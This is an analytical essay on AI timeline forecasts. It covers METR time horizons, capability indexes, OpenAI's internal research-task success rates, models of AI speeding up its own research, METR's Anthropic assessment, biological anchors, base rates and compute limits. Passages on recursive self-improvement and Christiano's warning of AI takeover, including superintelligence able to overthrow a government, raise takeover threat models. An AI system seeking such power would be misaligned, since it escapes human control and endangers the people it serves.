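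The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a machine. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus rejects the premise that AI systems can be rated this way. An observer quoted by Second Thoughts noted that models failed some tasks that take people under ten minutes and did well on others that take hours or days. A model's horizon is therefore an average over a particular set of tasks, and a different set could give a very different number.

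The 50% horizon may be too strict for some cyberattacks and far too lenient for automated research. An attacker who can retry many times does not need a reliable model. If a model succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. A developer who wants AI to run research without supervision needs a success rate far above 50%, because an unnoticed error can invalidate all the later work that depends on it.

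METR addressed some of these problems in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) tests public models on abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that the exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

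If that week is a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure, it can be compared with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different sets of tasks, but it shows no slowdown. The week also matches the top of Cotra's January range, months before the end of the year.

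Models did poorly on tasks that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that are easy to check may not carry over to work of this kind, since developers train models partly by rewarding answers that a computer can verify. It is much easier to verify that an attacker has gained access to a computer network than that a research direction is promising. The trend in task length is therefore better evidence about cyberattacks than about fully automated AI research.

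### A second trend from combined benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a capabilities index that does not rely on human working times. According to Todd, the index combined 37 benchmarks in spring 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability. The acceleration seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

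*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a news report in Russian, gives two recent growth rates for the index. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to figures in The Indian Express.

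Points on an index have no meaning outside it, so a forecaster must convert them into a measure such as the 80% horizon. Among the models that METR has tested, about five points have corresponded to one doubling of that horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months. Both are close to the doubling times calculated directly from the horizons. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the conversion was derived from METR's horizons.

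The conversion can also fail for an individual model. In spring 2026, Todd used Anthropic's index to predict an 80% horizon of about 6 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and called the result a key thing to watch. METR's figure was 3 hours 6 minutes, about half that. An error of one doubling shifts a forecast by about four months, which is small over a decade of progress but matters when the forecast covers only two years.

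### How AI performs on real research work

Until September 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how well AI handled real tasks inside the companies that build it. OpenAI then began to publish success rates for the research work its staff give to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

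These averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Work that appeared finished sometimes contained mistakes that people had to correct.

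Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, had already questioned the idea of an AI takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). With the new data, he argued more specifically in *The Real World vs the Graphs* in November that horizon charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the overstatement is growing.

Naam calculated an 80% horizon on real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which had released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure is generous because Naam raised it above the company's own number to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

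Naam then compared these results with the horizons that the capabilities index would predict, which were roughly 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times the real horizon) and 6 hours for Google (41 times). The original *AI 2027* scenario, whose forecasts its writers have since revised, was more than 100 times too high. Naam also found that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied. If that continued, the real horizon would fall further behind both projections.

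Naam had almost no comparable data from Anthropic and faults the company for not releasing any. The critique therefore leaves out the developer for which METR reported that the pace of progress had doubled.

#### Did the tasks change?

One reply is that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do, and OpenAI warns that its success rates depend partly on this. If researchers learn what agents are good at and hand over more of that work, the success rate could rise even if the models stay the same. But researchers may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, in which case the rate would understate how much the models have improved.

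The differences between kinds of work are large enough for this to matter. If researchers moved a fifth of their requests from writing code for finished models to monitoring training runs, the average would rise by about 11 percentage points, nearly half of the improvement that OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) provides some evidence for the opposite effect, reporting that researchers were giving agents more complex and longer-running tasks. The published figures don't show which effect was larger, so this reply weakens claims of slow growth and of fast growth equally.

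#### Whose working time?

A stronger reply is that METR's times come from generally skilled programmers who are new to the problem. A specialist in the field may finish the same task much faster, and Naam cites an estimate that the difference can be as much as tenfold. A task that METR counts as five hours might then take an expert at OpenAI only half an hour. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experts, part of the gap comes from timing different people rather than from any weakness in the models.

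A tenfold correction would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33 times to 3.3 times. If the index also overstated the horizon by a factor of two, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, the gap would shrink to about 1.7 times. But tenfold is the top of the estimate, and one model is little evidence of a general error, so a substantial gap probably remains.

The right scale also depends on the danger. For forecasts of automated AI research, the relevant scale is the expert's time, because agents must save time for people who know the company's code well. Naam's lower numbers are therefore the better guide. An intruder in an unfamiliar network is more like METR's testers, so METR's horizons may be more accurate for cyberattacks.

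#### Does the gap only cause a delay?

Exponential growth closes even large gaps fairly quickly. Naam accepts that a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. If AI can complete 16-minute tasks in October 2026, it needs 9.3 doublings to reach tasks that take a working month. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, it would get there in January 2030, 20 months later than the earlier calculation's date of May 2028. A doubling time of 89 days would bring the date to January 2029, and one of 196 days would move it to October 2031.

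This works only if horizons grow as fast on real tasks as on benchmarks, which Naam disputes. OpenAI's four success rates allow a rough check if we count tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours, and fit METR's type of curve through both points. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would mean doubling every 18 months.

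The check supports Naam on the 80% horizon but gives a much smaller slowdown at 50%. It is also fragile, because the 80% horizon is far shorter than the tasks used to calculate it. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been about 36 minutes. Naam used OpenAI's more detailed monthly figures, which are a better basis. But on METR's trend, the horizon would double only about once in the four months from June to October, and OpenAI changed its method between its two reports.

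Naam's evidence that the gap is large is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is widening, but the date when AI could complete month-long tasks depends heavily on whether it is widening. Starting from 16 minutes, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work would reach a month in 2030 if it doubled every five months, or in about 2041 if it doubled every 18 months. Another year of data should help to distinguish these rates, because by October 2027 the horizon would be nearly an hour and a half at the faster rate and about 25 minutes at the slower one.

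## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

A simple extrapolation assumes a fixed doubling time. Other forecasts let the doubling time change, because better AI may help researchers build still better AI. These forecasts give the earliest dates in the debate.

These forecasts depend on a feedback loop. AI adds to research labour by writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Researchers use that labour and computing power to find better algorithms and training methods. The new methods produce more capable AI from the same chips, and that AI adds still more labour.

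Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains researcher Tom Davidson's early model of this loop. The model starts with a programming assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work of creating the next AI. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and an AI that could do anything a human can would do all of it. Davidson's model put about three years between AI able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI followed within another year. Progress in the model was gradual, with no sudden breakthrough, but still very fast.

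### Why productivity rises more than progress

In October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR estimated that the company's rate of progress had only about doubled. The first figure is a *labour uplift*, or how many times more productive researchers are with AI than without it. The second is an *acceleration*, or how many times faster AI capabilities improve than at an earlier reference rate.

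An acceleration is normally much smaller than the labour uplift behind it, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Economists often describe such a combination of inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function:

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

Here R is research effort, L is labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour matters. If AI multiplies labour by u while computing power stays the same, research effort rises by a factor of u^α. The table shows the immediate acceleration for several illustrative values of α.

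| Labour uplift | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 12 times | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.8 |

With α at 0.4, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only about a third. The table also shows that AI would have to make researchers almost four times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast, which is why even a modest acceleration can be a remarkable finding.

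The function may overstate how much AI speeds up research, since it lets extra labour make up for missing computing power without limit. If researchers spend half of each project waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten, even infinitely fast labour could only double the pace.

AI could get around this limit by choosing better experiments, which would yield more progress from the same chips. Forecasters call this skill *research taste*. It covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, and it matters more to the earliest forecasts than coding.

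### When the loop sustains itself

A loop can speed up research without running away, because each discovery may make the next one harder to find. A simple version of the relationship is

g = R / A^β

where A is the quality of the algorithms, g is its growth rate and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After A doubles, researchers need 2^β times as much effort to keep A growing at the same rate.

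AI supplies some of the extra effort. Suppose that each doubling of A multiplies research effort by 2^r, with no new chips or staff. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(r−β), and the outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If r is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With r at 0.5 and β at 0.3, a first doubling of 6 months leads to doublings of about 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months.
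- If r is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer. With the two values swapped, the same 6 months lead to about 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months.

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than four years. Real progress would reach some physical limit before that, but it could go a long way first. In the second case, the loop gradually dies out unless the developer keeps adding chips or people.

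The value of r depends on what limits research. If AI replaces human labour, and the amount of AI labour grows in proportion to A, then r equals α in the Cobb-Douglas function. If computing power is scarce, α is low and a runaway loop is less likely. Improving research taste raises r above α. Whether AI research can run away on better algorithms alone therefore depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

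### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the best-known model of this kind, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. The model simulates many possible futures, drawing uncertain quantities from ranges the forecasters chose, and divides each future into three stages.

The first stage ends when AI can do all of a company's coding. The model starts from METR's trend in task length and a guess at the time horizon needed to automate all coding. It then adjusts the trend for possible shortages of chips, money or energy, and for AI's help with research. The horizon may also grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

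The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches the best human researcher's. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves. Further gains in coding matter less and less, because computing power limits experiments.

In the third stage, the *intelligence explosion*, AI improves itself without human researchers. This can lead to superintelligence, which in the model means an AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months of the superhuman AI researcher. In others, self-improvement slows down, and further progress has to wait for more chips. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the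 forecasters, the December version gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within a year.

The forecasters acknowledged that only some of the model's settings come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. An earlier version of the model informed *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". The December version moved the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later, with little new evidence, mainly because the forecasters had changed how they modelled automated research. Because a change of method can move the date this far, the forecast should have wide error bars.

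### What METR found at Anthropic

Until late 2026, these models were based on little direct evidence about how much AI was speeding up research. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the first detailed look by outsiders. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, where they interviewed staff and studied internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. They also studied Anthropic's analyses of acceleration and its forecasts for future models.

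By their clearest measurement, Anthropic's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two.

METR's overall estimate of a doubling was less exact. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the estimate, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. They limited the conclusion to well-specified tasks and were less sure about broader work.

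METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. But it thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The 80% therefore applies to the pace in October, while the index covers a whole year. Nobody has directly measured AI's share.

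Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, as KSL quotes the report. But Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could soon change. METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

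METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions force the public to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Full disclosure might not have settled the matter, since researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He promised a separate analysis by Anthropic within weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

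The secrecy can hide strong evidence for a speed-up as well as weak evidence. KSL reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Outsiders who relied on the public report would have underestimated the speed of progress.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

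The pace of progress can double because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow. METR itself warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that is behind can speed up by adopting methods its rivals already use, but its progress should slow again once it catches up.

Comparisons with other developers give this explanation some support. OpenAI's internal capabilities index has recently risen only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's index, which covers the whole industry. The indexes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that OpenAI's pace has doubled, as Anthropic's has.

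Catching up does not explain all of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit an unchanged trend with a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived. The scores of the newer, unreleased models no longer fit that pattern. METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in its safety report for Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR's figure includes the unreleased models. If there had been only a single jump, the measured acceleration would have shrunk as more models arrived, but it has grown.

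Other inputs may also have contributed, such as staff, data and computing power for experiments, though METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power. METR lists these non-AI factors, along with the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The estimate could also be too low, because METR might have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently increased again, and because the index has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world effects had grown.

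The employees' estimate of a twelvefold uplift adds little to the case. It came partly from informal Slack polls, and METR rated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. The employees put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May, citing its sample size, framing and previous research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

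Changes in the polls could still be informative, because a constant bias would cancel out. Employees reported about twice the uplift they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If they exaggerate by the same factor each time, their true productivity also doubled. With α at 0.4, that would speed up progress by about another third. However, employees may have exaggerated more as they became more enthusiastic about the models.

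Lifland and colleagues combine METR's estimated doubling with its guess that AI accounts for 80% of it, and attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. This matches taking AI's share on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. The same method gives about 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's evidence suggests a larger effect, but the low end of its range is consistent with Greenblatt's expectation.

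### The forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved the superhuman AI researcher to 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the largest single reason for the change, and they used several methods to turn it into dates:

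| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming a runaway loop without extra chips | Sometime in 2027 |
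| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on data from one company over roughly a year, and several use METR's estimate directly. If Anthropic's recent speed-up was partly catching up, several of the dates will move later together. Davidson's model also applies only if the loop sustains itself, which is the point in dispute.

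The last method needs particular care because it keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven acceleration by November 2026, so the method discards more than 96% of the simulations. That is reasonable if the acceleration is certain, but the discarded simulations still matter if METR's estimate could be wrong.

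A 4% chance that the acceleration is at least 1.7 rises to 29% after METR's conclusion, if METR would be ten times as likely to reach that conclusion when the acceleration is that high as when it is lower. If METR would be fifty times as likely, the chance rises to 68%. The forecasters could discount the 4% because it came from a faulty model, but that would also cast doubt on the model's predictions of what happens next. They looked for the fault, but described that analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

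The dates moved later when the simulations also had to match a much smaller AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. A single high reading is consistent with either explosive or slower growth in AI's contribution, but a second reading rules out some of the most explosive futures.

#### How close the milestone would have to be

The 2027 dates also imply that AI can already speed up AI research substantially, or soon will. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's previous median for the superhuman AI researcher was about 2030. If the milestone was four years away at the old pace, a steady doubled pace would reach it in late 2028. Reaching it by the end of 2027 would require progress to average about 3.5 times the old pace.

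The straight-line method reaches the milestone in July or September 2027 without any further acceleration. If the recent pace is about double the old one, then in November 2026 the milestone was only 16 to 20 months away at the old pace. The forecast therefore depends on AI already being a good judge of research. In the typical simulation that matched METR's estimate, AI's research taste in September 2026 already equalled that of a median human researcher.

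Other evidence from the same autumn fits poorly with that starting point. Models had designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Naam's figures for real research tasks also showed *AI 2027* far ahead of reality, although its forecasters now calculate that the AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Both comparisons can be right if AI assistants speed up skilled people long before the assistants can work alone. In that case, the acceleration is weaker evidence of when AI will replace researchers.

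The blogger thezvi, who takes the risk of superintelligence very seriously, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same report, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Even without a slowdown, thezvi would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028.

#### Christiano and the example of mathematics

Paul Christiano reached a similar view, partly through different reasoning. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. Speaking only for himself in three lectures in November 2026, he argued that AI capabilities would probably improve much faster within a year or two, as AI automated its own research.

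Dwarkesh Patel summarised Paul Christiano's forecast as a one-in-three chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) also quotes Christiano's own, less precise words, which were that there was a "reasonable chance" that developers would produce AI much better than humans at almost everything in a year. He also warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). A takeover is a different event from the arrival of the capability, and its likelihood also depends on what goals AI systems have and how well people control them.

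Christiano argued that AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade. If the same happened in machine learning, AI would improve at a similar speed. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it.

In the Cobb-Douglas function, α is close to 1 for mathematics, because mathematicians need few experiments and progress depends almost entirely on labour. A hundredfold increase in labour could then make progress nearly a hundred times as fast. In machine learning, with α at 0.4, the same increase would make progress about six times as fast, which would still compress six years of AI progress into one. Mathematics therefore shows how quickly AI can overtake experts once it acquires the right skills, but AI would probably speed up experimental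 fields by less.

### What a doubled pace implies

Steady progress in AI has required rapidly growing numbers of chips and researchers because ideas get harder to find. Growth economists build this requirement into *semi-endogenous* models, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that Davidson's model uses one. METR found a doubling surprising for the same reason. Given diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power, some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast.

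AI labour could be that input, but a doubled pace does not show that the loop will run away. At least three futures fit the same reading:

- AI gives research a single large boost and then improves the process no further. The pace doubles at first and gradually returns to its old value, which leaves AI permanently ahead of the old trend.
- The loop is real but weak. AI keeps adding to research effort, though by less than the growing difficulty of new ideas, and the pace settles at a higher level.
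- The loop sustains itself. Each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, and the pace keeps rising.

The weak loop can produce the doubling that METR reported. If chips and other outside inputs raise research effort at a rate n, the rate of progress settles at n/β without AI's help and at n/(β − r) with it. When r is half of β, AI's help doubles the rate. A doubling in the rate of progress might therefore be permanent without leading to an explosion. Progress would still slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

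Even in the weak loop, a capability that was four years away at the old pace would arrive in two, so a law that takes three years to put in place would come too late. In the runaway loop, the most dangerous improvements would also come close together at the end, when legislators would have the least time to react.

The capabilities index may not distinguish the three futures soon enough to help. A year of data from Anthropic produced an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which fits a pace that is slowly fading or still rising. Another year of data at that precision would end in October 2027, after several of the dates in the AI Futures Project's forecast. Direct tests of research taste could give an earlier answer, as could the kind of access to other companies that METR had at Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google showed the same doubling, Anthropic catching up would be a poor explanation for it.

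## Forecasts from computing power, money and base rates

The forecasts that put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rely heavily on about a year of data from one company. Forecasters using older methods draw on longer records to estimate how much computation AI will need and when developers can afford it, or how often ambitious research projects succeed. Their dates run from about 2030 to the next century, and a few assumptions explain most of that range.

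### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, long before she joined METR. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, compared AI with brains to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). She then projected when a developer could afford that much. Researchers count computation in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Her main anchors used the formula

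Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the computation a model performs per second of its own experience, and K·P^α is the number of training examples that a model with P parameters (its adjustable numbers) needs. H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how many seconds of experience each example takes. H is about one second for a model learning to predict the next word, and could be years for a model learning from the results of long projects. H differs from METR's time horizon.

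Cotra set F at around 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and P at around 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the brain's number of synapses. She thought H could be anything from one second to several years and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate for the training computation ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on H. She gave less weight to anchors based on the human genome, on what a brain computes during one lifetime, and on what all animal brains computed during evolution.

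Once a forecaster has a requirement, the rest is division:

years to wait = log₁₀(required ÷ available) / log₁₀(yearly growth)

The growth rate refers to *effective compute*, computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, roughly what Cotra expected, getting there would take 22 years, until 2042. The actual growth was about 10.7-fold a year, at which rate it would take 12 years, until 2032. Cotra's full model averaged over many possible compute requirements and gave a median of about 2050. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the median was 2040 with her aggressive settings and 2090 with her conservative ones.

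Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, but she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall in growth. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on this assumption than on any other main part of the model.

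In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and the date for AGI moved to 2030. This shows the method could have worked with better inputs. It is weaker evidence that AGI will arrive in 2030, because nobody has been able to check the estimate of how much compute AGI would require, and the corrected date assumes that effective compute will keep growing about tenfold a year.

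Astral Codex Ten notes that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. A forecaster confident in one extreme would still get a very different date, because going from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP takes about 13 years at the growth rate Cotra expected and 7 years at the actual one.

Cotra revised her forecast before most of this evidence came in. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median to 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she now thought AI would only need to automate most AI research, since it could soon produce AI that automated the other sciences. She had also underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

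Forecasters still use Cotra's framework, but with less biology. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model based its effective-compute requirement on METR's time horizons. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research found that Cotra's model was too confident because it used single values instead of ranges for key growth rates, a weakness still worth checking for in its successors. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

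### Base rates

A *base rate* is how often something happens in general, before one looks at the details of a particular case. For an event that has never happened, the simplest starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially treats every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of success within the next m years is

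m / (n + m + 1)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied this to AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. That gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of AGI by 2036. Other starting years give very different answers. The last two columns repeat the calculation assuming AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026.

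| Counting starts in | By 2036, as seen in 2020 | By 2029, as seen at the end of 2026 | By 2036, as seen at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 (industrial revolution) | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| 1956 (Dartmouth meeting) | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| 2000 (brain-scale computation becomes affordable) | 43% | 10% | 27% |

The definition of a trial matters just as much. When Davidson counted each year of one researcher's work as a trial, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 20% to 71%. With so many trials, the formula's result is close to the share of all AI research up to 2036 that takes place after 2020. A result of 71% therefore implies about two and a half times as much research between 2020 and 2036 as in all the years before.

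Laplace's rule also starts out far too optimistic. It implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. With a month as the unit, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Davidson's *semi-informative priors* correct this by choosing a realistic chance for the first trial. If that chance is 1 in X, the formula becomes

m / (X + n + m − 1)

and Laplace's rule is the special case in which X is 2. Davidson looked at comparable projects, including 11 major scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years, and settled on an X between 100 and 1,000. With X at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% counting from 1956 and 5% counting from 2000, so the starting year hardly matters any more. He also tried researcher-years and computation as trials, which gave higher figures because both were growing quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible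 range of 1% to 18%.

These calculations weaken the common argument that decades of failure show AGI is far away. With X at 300, 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because anyone who expected the project to take centuries already had a low estimate.

Davidson's method deliberately ignores how close AI is to the goal. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but by late 2026 it probably makes them too low. A base rate is now most useful for showing how strong the other evidence must be to support a forecast. With X at 300 and a start in 1956, the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2029 is 0.8%. To raise that to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 120 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2029 as if it does not. Someone who starts from the 10% in the table needs a factor of only nine.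 Two people can therefore agree about what METR found at Anthropic and still disagree widely about the chance of AGI by 2029.

### Limits on chips, power and money

The computation used to train leading models has grown about 3.6-fold a year. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, and the largest computing sites planned for 2026 could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷. The cost of each of the largest sites rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–35 billion in 2026, or about sixfold in two years. If that continued, a leading developer would need a site costing around $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030.

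Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons why growth is likely to slow before then. Investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will probably expand in smaller steps and check the returns after each one. Larger projects also take longer to get from the first decision to a finished product, because they need more electricity and more factory capacity for processors and memory chips, which suppliers need time to add.

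Prices suggest that computing power was already scarce in early 2026. Todd reports that it had been getting about 30% cheaper each year, but then rose in price by 30% in four months. Either a brief surge in demand or a lasting shortage could have caused this. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, Toby Ord defends the view that the tailwind behind much of AI progress since 2020 will halve in strength. He adds that the size of the slowdown would vary, because each way of using more computation has its own dynamics, and that researchers might find new ways to use it.

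*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. Developers would also run out of natural text to train on at around the same time. This prediction depends on AI not becoming a transformative commercial success by about 2029, which the revenue figures make doubtful. According to Todd, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The cost of the largest sites grew about 2.4-fold a year. If revenue keeps growing faster than costs, shortages of chips and power will probably limit growth before money does.

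### Can better algorithms replace more chips?

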